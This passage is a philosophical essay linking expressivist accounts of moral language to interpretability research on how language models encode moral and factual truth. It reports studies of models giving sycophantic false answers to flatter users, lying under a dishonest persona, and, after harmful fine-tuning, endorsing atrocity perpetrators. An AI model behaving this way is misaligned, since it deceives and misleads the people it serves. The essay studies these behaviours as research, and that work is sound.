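"Tom lied" rules out the pairs in which Tom didn't lie, and "Lying is wrong" rules out the pairs in which the plan permits lying. "Tom did something wrong" depends on both the world and the plan, and it leaves only the pair in which Tom lied and the plan forbids lying. The conditional "If Tom lied, he did something wrong" rules out every pair that its "if" part leaves and its "then" part doesn't. The only such pair is the one in which Tom lied and the plan permits lying.

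We can now check an argument that mixes facts and morals. Someone who accepts the conditional has three pairs left. She then learns that Tom lied, which rules out the two pairs in which he told the truth. That leaves the same pair that "Tom did something wrong" leaves, so she has to accept that he did something wrong.

Geach's argument requires four plans, because a plan can rule out only lying, only getting your little brother to lie, both, or neither. "Lying is wrong" eliminates the two plans that permit lying. The conditional, "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong," eliminates the plan that rules out only lying. The remaining plan rules out both acts.

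The logical operations are the same for moral and factual sentences. "Not" exchanges the pairs a sentence leaves for those it strikes out, "and" keeps the pairs that both sentences leave, and "if" works as described. None of these operations depends on whether a sentence strikes out a pair because of its world or because of its plan, the extra coordinate that moral sentences use. A system that reasoned in this way could use a single procedure to accept, reject and combine claims of both kinds, but it would still need different grounds for striking out worlds and for striking out plans.

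The table departs from Gibbard only by including a plan that permits lying without requiring it, whereas Gibbard's hyperplanners always decide either for an act or against it. Suppose one plan forbids lying, one is indifferent to it, and one requires it. "Lying is not wrong" rules out only the plan that forbids lying, while "Not lying is wrong" also rules out the indifferent plan. Without the indifferent plan, both sentences would rule out the same plan, and two of Unwin's three readings would be the same. James Dreier repaired Gibbard's account by allowing hyperplanners to be indifferent, which is different from being undecided.

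Schroeder is still dissatisfied. The table guarantees that "Lying is wrong" conflicts with "Lying is not wrong" because we defined "not" so that they would leave different pairs. It doesn't explain what state of mind a person is in when she thinks lying is not wrong, or why that state conflicts with disapproval. This is a fair complaint about a theory of human minds. It has less force for an artificial system that stores pairs and strikes them out, since it clearly can't both keep a pair and strike it out. For such a system, it would be doubtful whether striking out a plan amounts to disapproving of anything.

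### One attitude for every sentence

Schroeder's own solution comes from asking why "Grass is green" never had this problem. Imagine a theory on which people who think that grass is green have a special attitude towards grass, believing-green, which has no parts. That theory would have no room for the thought that grass is not green. Real belief does have room, because it consists of a general attitude, belief, and a content, that grass is green, and "not" can go into the content. So disapproval needs parts as well. Schroeder suggests that to disapprove of lying is to be for blaming people for lying, where being for something is a very general positive attitude towards it. There is now a place for each "not":

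- Jon is not for blaming for lying.
- Jon is for not blaming for lying.
- Jon is for blaming for not lying.

Thinking that lying is wrong conflicts with thinking that it isn't wrong, because nobody can consistently be for two incompatible things, just as nobody can consistently intend both to go and to stay. Geach's argument is valid for the same reason. Let A be blaming for lying and B be blaming for getting your little brother to lie. The first premise expresses being for A, and the conditional expresses being for (not-A or B). By ordinary logic, A and (not-A or B) together entail B, so someone who accepts both premises and is for not-B is for things that can't go together.

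The sentence "If Tom lied, he did something wrong" combines a factual clause with a moral one. The rule for "if" takes the contents of states of being for and produces the content of another such state. It can't apply to "Tom lied" if that clause expresses an ordinary belief and belief is a different kind of attitude. In *Synopsis of Being For*, Schroeder (2009) explains that his solution requires every sentence in the language to express the same underlying kind of attitude. So either belief is a special case of the desire-like attitude that moral sentences express, or both are forms of something more basic. In *Being For* (2008), his candidate for the belief that Tom lied is, roughly, being for proceeding as if Tom lied.

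This creates a new difficulty with "not". Applied to that state, the rule gives the state of being for not proceeding as if Tom lied. But the belief that Tom didn't lie is stronger, since someone with no view on whether he lied might also be for not proceeding as if he lied. Schroeder therefore has each sentence express a pair of states, where one state's content is at least as strong as the other's. "Tom lied" expresses being for proceeding as if he lied, together with being for not proceeding as if he didn't. Negating both contents and swapping their places gives what "Tom didn't lie" should express, which is being for proceeding as if he didn't lie, together with being for not proceeding as if he did.

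The speaker in the earlier example keeps one list for the moral claims she accepts and another for the factual ones. Deflationism gave no reason to think she was unusual. Schroeder's theory gives some reason, because on it she has the same attitude towards the claims on both lists, and words like "if" and "not" work on the contents of that attitude whatever their subject. Keeping two lists would be an extra complication that needed explaining. The theory doesn't strictly rule this out, since it is a theory of meaning, and a brain or a network could realize one kind of attitude in two places. But it predicts uniform processing more directly than a theory of the word "true" can.

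Schroeder's version of expressivism also weakens the inference from overlapping representations to cognitivism. The inference assumes that states which share a representation are states of the same kind. Schroeder's expressivist can accept this, because she holds that moral judgments and factual beliefs are both states of "being for". To reach cognitivism, one would also have to show that the shared kind is descriptive rather than practical.

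Schroeder acknowledges two serious problems with his account. Treating belief as a form of being for threatens to erase the contrast between beliefs and attitudes that made expressivism attractive. His pairs give the right results for "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", but he argues that the method can't be extended to some other parts of natural language, including "might", tense and "most". He concludes that expressivism is coherent and interesting but "an extremely unpromising hypothesis" about the language we speak. By 2009 he was more sympathetic, and thought the remaining problems worth working on. Ordinary text often uses "might", "was" and "most", so his theory as it stands also can't be a complete account of what a language model learns from text.

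Other philosophers doubt that expressivists need to accept this. In a paper on negation, Sinclair defends two accounts and rejects Schroeder's argument that only one kind is available. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* agrees with Schroeder that expressivists need more structure, but puts it in a quantifier, a word like "all" or "some", instead of in the attitude. *Against Being For* (2022) argues that Schroeder's theory of belief does not achieve what it is meant to. It also lists several rivals, including one by Horgan and Timmons based on commitment and one by Sebastian Köhler based on functional role. These rivals all attempt to give a general theory of belief, with moral and factual beliefs as two varieties. An expressivist who adopts one of them can expect common treatment of the two without saying that belief is being for.

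### Could minimalism do the job more cheaply?

Blackburn thinks we should judge philosophical theories by their advantages and disadvantages, and Alan Thomas, in *Minimalism and quasi-realism*, uses this standard to criticize quasi-realism. A minimalist about truth has no Frege-Geach problem, because she accepts that "Lying is wrong" can be true. The sentence can then follow an "if" like any other, and ordinary logic applies to it. Quasi-realists get the same result by revising the relation between logic and truth everywhere, so that logic applies to commitments of all kinds.

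Minimalism is simpler, but it leaves out something that expressivists set out to explain. The equivalence schema entitles a speaker to use "Lying is wrong" in a conditional. It doesn't explain what state she is in when she accepts the conditional, or how that state leads her to disapprove of getting little brothers to lie. Horwich's suggestion that people call something good when and only when they want it has the same gap, since someone who says "If it's good, I'll buy two" may not want it yet. Anyone who hopes to learn about minds or models from their internal states needs to know what these states are and what they do.

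Thomas's second argument starts from Blackburn's view that we project our attitudes when we talk about morality. This view is interesting only if we do something else when we talk about cats. To mark the contrast, Thomas says, the quasi-realist needs a more than minimal notion of truth for talk about cats. But if she has that notion, she also has a classical account of logic, and it is hard to see why she should revise logic everywhere to accommodate ethics.

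Gibbard's pairs suggest a partial answer, because they keep the contrast without using two notions of truth. Factual claims concern the world coordinate and moral claims concern the plan coordinate. A critic can then ask why one coordinate concerns how things are and the other what to do. A quasi-realist who is a minimalist about "fact" and "represents" can't use those notions to answer, so she has to point to the different roles the coordinates play. Evidence about the vase bears on whether Tom lied, while a person's plan affects what she does when a lie would get her out of trouble.

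## Why would a system trained on text encode moral and factual claims alike?

Gibbard's and Schroeder's theories are about what human speakers mean, and a language model need not have arrived at anything like them. The model's training text gives a more direct reason to expect overlap in how it encodes moral and factual claims. This reason does not depend on a theory of truth, so a correspondence theorist could accept it too. It also helps explain why a system would keep one list of accepted claims instead of two, which deflationism left open.

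### Learning from use

In pre-training, a language model is trained to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model slightly to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Developers don't label which sentences are true or which make moral claims. If the model comes to treat two kinds of sentence differently, the difference must have helped it predict text or been a by-product of something that did.

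The difference between moral and factual claims often doesn't help a model predict text. Suppose one person in an online argument writes "Lying to the dying is wrong" and another writes "Mercury is the hottest planet". The reply to either might be "That's not true", probably followed by a reason against the claim, or "Exactly", probably followed by a reason for it. A model can predict both conversations better if it tracks whether the writers accept or reject a claim, and it can do this in the same way whatever the claim is about. People also use "right" and "wrong" for both answers and acts, which encourages the same treatment.

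Moral claims have some patterns of their own. English speakers say "I find lying wrong", but not "I find the table made of wood". *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies* reports that sentences such as "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" are largely unacceptable, though less so than "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong". So people's writing links moral claims to disapproval as well as to belief. A good predictor of text should learn both links, so we should expect its representations of moral and factual claims to overlap only partly.

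Some philosophers think the grammar of moral sentences is evidence against noncognitivism. In *Moral Non-Cognitivism and the Grammar of Morality*, Blome-Tillmann argues that if moral sentences had no truth conditions, our best theories of how grammar determines what a sentence can be used to do, such as assert or command, would be wrong. If he is right, we can learn something about moral sentences themselves from the grammar of a model's training text. But his argument is a problem for Ayer but not for quasi-realists who accept the minimalist schemas.

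Models learn a good deal about morality from prediction alone. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Models with only pre-training already represented these concerns along separable directions. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) follows this learning through the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. By step 1,000, a probe could distinguish sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". Probes for moral meaning that depends on how several words combine began to work only at about step 5,000. Their accuracy levelled off near 77%, compared with 97% for single words.

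### Why it pays to track truth

A model might represent whether a claim is true because doing so helps it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to go on to write that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. It needs to infer only one bit of information, whether the passage is reliable.

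They checked the hypothesis on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event by how certain it was that the event happened. Of the mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.00044. The actual probability was about twice that, 0.0009. So if one mention in an article is certain-false, another mention in that article has about a 4% chance of being certain-false, instead of about 2%.

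This is weaker support than it seems. The labels follow FactBank, a scheme that records how a text presents an event. "Certain-false" can therefore mark a merger that, according to the article, never took place, and an accurate article about a failed merger might contain several such mentions. The result shows that denials cluster in news articles, but the hypothesis is about false assertions. False assertions plausibly cluster too, because some writers are more careful than others, but showing that would need a different test.

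### A four-token world

Ravfogel and colleagues built a miniature language to test whether clustering is enough to produce a truth direction. Every passage has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. In a reliable passage both attributes are correct, and in an unreliable one both are drawn at random.

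The "correct" attribute here is just the one that most often follows the subject in training. If "Rome" had followed "capital of France" in most passages, "Rome" would have counted as true. The model has no access to France or Churchill, and nothing in the set-up gives the tokens a meaning.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer. In the main experiment, 99% of passages were reliable, and training went through two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, the model memorised the correct attributes and predicted them confidently even in passages that had begun with a mistake. A probe could tell reliable passages from unreliable ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute when the first was wrong.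 This second phase came later when 99.9% of passages were reliable, and it never came when all of them were, presumably because there were no unreliable passages to distinguish.

The truth direction depends on layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a list of activations to a fixed length. In a simplified example, the first coordinate of a point is always 1, and the second is the difference between the attribute the model has just read and the one it has stored. If the attributes match, the point is (1, 0). If they don't, it is (1, 2) or (1, −2), depending on the mistake. Before normalisation, no linear probe can pick out the matching case, because its point lies midway between the other two.

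Rescaling each point to length 1 leaves the matching point at (1, 0) and moves the others to about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89). A probe that reads only the first coordinate can then separate the matching point from the others with a cut-off of 0.7. In the one-layer model, probes did no better than chance before the rescaling and worked after it. The rescaling also makes the model's prediction of the second attribute more confident in the matching case, because less of the vector's length lies in other directions. These effects depend on whether what the model reads matches what it remembers, not on the subject matter.

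The results are less uniform in more realistic models. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases when they trained transformers with two to nine layers on English sentences, paired so that true ones went with true ones. In Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, putting two false sentences instead of true ones before a factual statement made the correct ending about 4.5 times less probable. Adding the truth direction to the model's activations tended to make the correct ending more probable again. But in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training, truth became readable gradually, while the model was still memorising. They found no sign that layer normalisation was responsible there, and they present their mechanism as one possible route among others.

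### The same calculation with moral verdicts

Ravfogel and colleagues calculate how much a model benefits from tracking reliability, but they don't consider moral claims. The moral version below is a new calculation.

Suppose the subjects are acts, such as lying or breaking a promise, and the only attributes are "wrong" and "permissible". Each act has a usual verdict, and each passage gives two verdicts. In 80% of passages, both are the usual ones. In the other 20%, the writer in effect tosses a coin for each. The model has memorised the usual verdicts and has to predict the second verdict in a passage.

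Training penalises a language model more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the actual next token. If that probability was p, the penalty in bits is log₂(1/p), which is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when p is 100%.

Suppose first that the model doesn't use the first verdict to predict the second. The second verdict is the usual one in all the reliable passages and half the unreliable ones, so with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The model's average loss is lowest when it gives the usual verdict that probability. The loss is then 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.469 bits.

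If the model uses the first verdict, there are two cases.

| First verdict | Share of passages | Chance that the second verdict is the usual one | Average cost of predicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual one | 90% | 94.4% | 0.310 bits |
| Not the usual one | 10% | 50% | 1 bit |

An unusual first verdict means that the passage is unreliable, so the second is a coin toss. A usual first verdict raises the probability that the passage is reliable to 0.8/0.9, or 89%. Half of the remaining 11% will give the usual second verdict by luck, so the second verdict is usual about 94% of the time. Encoding the second verdict therefore takes an average of 0.9 × 0.310 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.379 bits, which is about 0.09 bits fewer than without the first verdict.

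When 80% of passages are reliable, Ravfogel and colleagues' formula gives a saving of 0.72 bits in the limit of very many possible attributes. Someone who picks a capital at random from a long list will almost never pick the right one, so a single claim is enough to show whether a passage is reliable. The saving is smaller with only two verdicts because a careless writer is right half the time. Even with perfect information about which passages were reliable, a model would save only 0.27 bits. Longer passages increase the saving, from 0.09 bits with one earlier verdict to about 0.16 with two.

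This calculation is the same whether "wrong" describes acts or expresses an attitude towards them. The numbers don't change if we replace the acts with substances and the verdicts with "soluble" and "insoluble", or if we replace the verdicts with "boo" and "hooray". In each case, the model predicts text better if it tracks whether a passage follows the usual pattern, and a probe could learn to extract that information. A noncognitivist can therefore predict that a model trained on text will encode something like truth for moral claims, while denying that those claims describe anything.

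### Would it be the same bit?

So far, this gives a model separate reasons to track reliability about moral claims and about factual claims. The overlap requires it to use at least partly the same representation for both, and clustering gives it a reason to do that only if people who are reliable about one kind of claim tend to be reliable about the other. Suppose a passage begins with a claim about a capital and ends with a verdict on lying. If people who get capitals right are no more likely than others to give the usual verdict on lying, the first claim doesn't help the model predict the verdict.

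In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that models sort the sources of their text into groups with similar beliefs and styles, some more truthful than others. They trained small transformers on arithmetic written by imaginary authors, using operators that each had a true and a false reading. In one version, some authors used the true reading of nearly every operator and others almost never did. A probe trained to detect truthful answers on half of the operators also worked on the other half. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, and the probe's results on the unseen operators varied much more.

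A shared direction for moral and factual claims would help a model predict text if the same writers tend to be careful about both. An encyclopedia or a quality newspaper probably rarely gets capital cities wrong and rarely defends cruelty, while some forums do both. But nobody seems to have measured how strong the correlation is, and many careful writers have unusual moral views. The work of Ravfogel and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because they trained each of their English-language models on only one kind of fact and left generalisation between kinds to later work.

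Shared use is a second reason for a common representation, and it doesn't depend on the correlation. "That's not true", "Exactly" and "if" work the same way with either kind of claim, so a model that represents acceptance once can use it to predict the text that follows both. This seems to me the stronger reason, because almost all text shares this grammar, whereas the correlation depends on who writes what. Boos and hoorays don't share it. A model trained on them might save just as many bits by tracking the usual pattern, but there would be less reason for it to use the same direction as it does for facts.

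### Truth or a shared outlook

The calculation treated unusual moral verdicts as random, but people who disagree about morality mostly do so consistently. Suppose 80% of passages come from one community and 20% from another, which gives the opposite verdict on every act. The uncertainty about the second verdict is 0.72 bits without the first verdict and zero with it, because one verdict reveals which community is speaking. This reduction in uncertainty is about eight times as large as before. Real communities agree about most acts, so the actual reduction would be smaller, but a model may still improve its predictions more by learning whose outlook a passage reflects than by learning whether the writer is careless.

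Training doesn't necessarily favour the correct outlook either. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a mistaken one. When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all the possible mistaken ones. Copying the frequencies in the text would have given 50%. When every mistake followed the same false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, so the model did not favour it. The correct solution did get slightly more than half against one consistent false rule, which altered only a single step. Still, if a consistent mistake in arithmetic can survive training, there is no reason to think that a consistent moral outlook would disappear because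 it was mistaken, if moral outlooks can be mistaken at all.

So a probe that sorts moral claims into acceptable and unacceptable may be detecting agreement with the most common outlook in the training text. Yu and colleagues cite work finding that mostly English training text pulls models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They also cite evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the inferred identity of the person asking, as one would expect if the models track the outlooks of different communities.

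The same doubt applies to factual claims, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges, though researchers have more ways to test it there. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that models represent truth and accepted belief differently. A probe that separated what people in a past era believed from what they would have thought false was almost at right angles to the truth probe. The truth probe was therefore not simply tracking whether some community had accepted a claim, although it might still have tracked present-day consensus, or how likely or coherent a text is.

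Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of the open OLMo 3 models saved throughout pre-training. They gave the models obvious truths and falsehoods as examples, then asked about common misconceptions and about claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The models kept switching between answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true, and more training did not steadily improve them. This fits badly with the four-token world, where a model first memorises the facts and then learns to track truth.

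The Mercury test seems hard to run on moral claims. It needs claims that sound wrong to most people but are known to be correct, and people who disagree about morality would disagree about which claims those are. Researchers could instead use verdicts that most people accept only after long reflection. That would distinguish first impressions from considered opinion, but not considered opinion from moral truth.

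All of this concerns pre-training, but developers then train models further to follow instructions and behave well, which changes these representations. Yu and colleagues found that this later training reorganizes some of the structure among moral concerns. Ying and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic falsehoods, which flatter a user by agreeing with her, lie farther from those for other kinds of falsehood after this training than before it. If moral and factual claims overlap more or less in a finished chatbot than the patterns of ordinary text would lead us to expect, the later training may be the reason.

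## What overlap has been measured in language models?

There are reasons to expect a model trained on ordinary text to encode moral and factual verdicts similarly, but they don't tell us how similar the encodings are. Ying and colleagues come closest to measuring this, because they ran the same probes on ethical items and on several kinds of non-moral claim. They found a partial overlap. How much that overlap has to do with moral judgment depends on what their ethical items are and on what counts as a shared direction.

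### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues did most of their work on the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical ("99 < 100"), fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Google's Gemini wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four types, half of them false, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones by hand. The ethical examples are 4,000 short scenarios from ETHICS, an older benchmark of moral judgment.

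Each probe's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random ranking scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false items above true ones.

Each probe scored above 0.95 on the type it was trained on and also worked well on the other four types. The comparison is slightly biased towards transfer, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the kind of probe that transferred best on average.

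The same probes failed on two kinds of lie. To produce sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, first without any context and then with an invented user biography, such as one of a Stanford physics professor who says which answer she prefers. In 8.5% of cases the model switched from its original answer to the user's. Probes trained on the five truth types scored only about 0.55 at telling these answers from honest ones.

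The other kind of lie reverses the user's expectations. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the instruction, and Ying and colleagues count it as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth regardless of context should have ranked these items in reverse order, while one that tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected should have ranked them correctly. The truth probes did neither, and again scored about 0.55. A probe trained on these inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types. Reversing its sign would have given 0.72, so it had learned something about literal truth, but with the opposite sign.

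But a probe trained on all the data at once, including both kinds of lie, did well on every type of item, so at least one direction separates the honest items from the dishonest ones in all of them.

A probe built from factual statements classifies moral verdicts on conduct far better than it classifies flattering answers to chemistry questions, although those answers are also factual claims. We would expect the opposite if the deepest division in the model were between facts and values. Whether a probe transfers seems to depend at least as much on the circumstances in which the model makes a claim as on the claim's subject.

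### What the ethical items are

Ying and colleagues presented the ethical items differently from the other four types, in which the user asks for a fact and the assistant states the claim. In the ethical items, the user describes an act, such as telling the jury the correct information, and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong." The probe averages the model's activations over the assistant's reply.

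So the items do contain a moral assertion, although a thin one. The same two sentences recur through 4,000 scenarios, and only the word "this" refers to what is being judged. None is a general claim like "Cruelty is wrong", and none places the moral claim inside a longer sentence, the kind of embedding that raises the Frege-Geach problem.

It is also unclear what the labels mark. The definition of ethical truth concerns behaviour, but Ying and colleagues describe all five collections as sets of true and false statements and don't explain how they matched verdicts with acts. There are two natural ways to match them. The second act in this table is an invented counterpart to theirs.

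| Act | Reply | Label if it marks a correct verdict | Label if it marks ethical conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| I told the jury the correct information | "This is not wrong" | positive | positive |
| I told the jury the correct information | "This is wrong" | negative | positive |
| I told the jury a lie | "This is wrong" | positive | negative |
| I told the jury a lie | "This is not wrong" | negative | negative |

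If the labels mark correct verdicts, transfer means that an acceptable moral verdict resembles a true factual claim, which the argument for cognitivism requires. If they mark ethical conduct, transfer means that descriptions of good behaviour resemble true claims, whatever the assistant says about them. That would be stranger, and would suggest that the probe responds to something else the two have in common, perhaps how normal or agreeable they are. If each act came only with its fitting verdict, just the first and third rows would remain, so every verdict would be correct and an ethical probe could sort the items by detecting the word "not".

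Several of Ying and colleagues' later analyses leave out the ethical items. They call their full collection FLEED, after the initials of its five truth types, but use a group called FLED for some comparisons. They don't explain the second name, but it has one fewer E, and the appendix refers to four truth types in the same connection. They used FLED to show that chatbot training moves flattery away from plain truth. Probes trained on FLED scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the finished chatbot. This comparison doesn't show whether the same training moved moral verdicts closer to factual ones or further away.

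A probe with only two classes also has to put every sentence in one class or the other, even a sentence that is neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on three mistaken assumptions, and they propose a probe with more than two classes. A probe with a class for sentences that are neither true nor false could test Ayer's view by showing whether "Cruelty is wrong" is grouped with "Paris is in France" or with "Down with cruelty!" It would be a poor test of quasi-realism, since quasi-realists, like realists, expect the moral sentence to be grouped with the one about Paris.

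### Why directions can look unrelated and still agree

Ying and colleagues were partly responding to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian et al., 2025), which seems to contradict their results. That paper found that the truth directions for different tasks are almost at right angles, and that probes trained on one task often fail on others. If a model's representations of truth in arithmetic and in geography are unrelated, it would be odd for either to share much with its representation of morality.

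Ying and colleagues think much of this conflict comes from how researchers measure angles. Nearly all the variation across items in Llama's 8,192 coordinates lies along fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights on the remaining directions hardly affect its classifications, but they count fully towards the angle between two probes.

Suppose the dots lie in two dimensions, with first coordinates around 10 or −10 and second coordinates around 0.1 or −0.1. One probe has weights (1, 10) and another has weights (1, −10), so they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98. Both probes still classify every dot the same way. For example, the dot at (10, 0.1) scores 11 on the first probe and 9 on the second, and the dot at (−10, 0.1) scores −9 and −11.

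Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects this by weighting each coordinate by the variance of the data along it. Here the variances are 100 and 0.01, so the weighted product of the two probes is 1 × 1 × 100 + 10 × (−10) × 0.01 = 99. Each probe's squared weighted length is 101, so their similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, instead of −0.98.

The correction makes a large difference in the real model. Probes for definitional and empirical truth transfer almost perfectly, at 0.99, although the ordinary cosine between most pairs of probes is close to zero. Across all pairs, ordinary cosine accounts for 56% of the variation in how well probes transfer, compared with 98% for the weighted version. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between ordinary cosine and transfer, which accounts for about 35% of the variation.

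The 98% figure is closer to a restatement of the agreement between moral and factual probes than an explanation of it. The weighted similarity of two probes is the correlation between the scores they give to the test items. One probe was trained on items of that type and sorts them almost perfectly, so any probe with closely matching scores must also sort them well. The result does show that a right angle between two truth directions is weak evidence that they have nothing in common. It doesn't account for everything Azizian and colleagues found, because some of their probes did fail on new tasks. Ying and colleagues respond to those failures with a jointly trained probe.

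### Shared directions, separate directions and steering

To find out how much the types of claim share, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all of them together, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and so on. The first five directions all worked on every type. The first direction's lowest accuracy on any type was 0.85, for logical claims.

After the directions that several types shared were deleted, most new probes trained on a single type did well on that type and little better than chance on the others. So the model seems to have both broad and narrow directions.

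Many directions are shared by some types of statement but not all. In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to sort true from false statements of one type, then retrained probes on the other types. The new probes still worked on the types they were trained on, but they transferred to some other types and no longer to others. To explain this, the researchers fitted a model that divides the space into parts shared by different groups of types. Parts shared by three to six types took up the most space, and one such group consists of the ethical, definitional and logical items. This grouping may appeal to philosophers who think we can know basic moral truths without observation. But the fitting method favours solutions with few parts, so other divisions could also describe the data.

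None of this shows that the model uses the shared directions. Ying and colleagues used 1,024 factual questions to test whether a smaller model, Llama-8B, does so. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same sort, such as another person's name, and measured how far the log probability of the correct answer exceeded that of the wrong one. Adding a direction specific to one type raised this margin by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second.

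These effects are small, and the paper acknowledges that the model's confidence changed but its answers did not reliably change. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the probability of the wrong one more. One possible reason is that it mixes information about facts with information about flattery. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Another possible reason is that the general direction may be a blend that probes can find but the model never uses. In that case, moral and factual verdicts would share a representation only in the sense that an observer can read both from the same direction.

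The steering test didn't include any moral questions, so it doesn't show whether a direction built from factual claims would change a model's verdict on lying, or whether one built from ethical items would change its answer about a capital city. Those experiments would be more useful for the inference to cognitivism.

### Truth and endorsement

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives some reason to doubt that a truth probe tracks whatever the model is currently willing to assert. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. They then took truth probes trained on plain modern facts and ran them on false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether.

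The study found that period belief and truth are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.003. This is weaker evidence that they are separate than it looks, because Ying and colleagues' definitional and empirical probes agree almost perfectly despite very low ordinary cosines.

The role-playing is better evidence. After training on 300 question-and-answer examples in character, the model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the probe's readings for claims the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by such claims 14.2% of the time. So it could speak fluently, and perhaps sincerely, as Darwin while the state that the probe reads hardly changed.

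The same scale somewhat supports the worry about plausibility. The period beliefs ended at 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38, before any training in character. They are all false, yet the probe placed them more than a third of the way from falsehood to truth. Something besides truth, perhaps how credible or familiar a claim sounds, affects the probe's readings, and it could also affect readings of verdicts like "This is not wrong."

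These claims are factual, but another part of the study is closer to morality. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, sometimes makes it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The study produced this effect in Llama-3.3-70B and applied truth probes again, after retraining them because the harmful training had rotated the truth direction. The false statements that moved furthest towards the truth denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible for them. These rose by 0.28 on average, while the change for neutral statements was near zero. The model also defended 56% of its false statements when challenged.

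Endorsing someone who committed an atrocity is presumably at least partly a moral judgment, and the researchers classified such endorsements as false, as most people would. If so, a probe built from plain facts registered a change in the model's moral outlook as well as in its view of history. This kind of overlap differs from transfer because two sorts of claim shifted together during training. The evidence is only suggestive, since some endorsements may contain factual claims about what a leader achieved, and those could account for the shift in the probe's readings.

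### How alike are moral verdicts to one another?

Ying and colleagues took all their ethical items from the commonsense morality part of the ETHICS benchmark. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes on all five parts: commonsense, justice, virtue, deontology (which concerns duties and rules) and utilitarianism (which concerns consequences). They studied six models, including Llama-3.3-70B.

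Probes for deontology worked fairly well on scenarios about virtue, but probes for commonsense morality did little better than chance on scenarios about justice. Together with Ying and colleagues' results, this suggests, surprisingly, that commonsense verdicts on conduct have more in common with claims about triangles than with verdicts about fairness in the same model. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different layers and prompts, but it is a reason not to extend Ying and colleagues' findings to every kind of moral claim.

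Xu and colleagues infer that models don't reduce ethics to a single scale from good to bad. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a probe can transfer poorly even when the model has a shared direction. They later found that their probes relied partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates. A probe that has learned the phrasing of commonsense items will fail on justice items even if the model represents the two verdicts similarly.

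*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses probes on small OLMo models with no chatbot training to distinguish sentences with moral content from matched neutral ones. There is one probe for each of the five concerns in Moral Foundations Theory and one for a sixth, liberty. The six probe directions have an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. Moral subjects therefore seem to have something in common that other subjects lack. However, each probe was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences.

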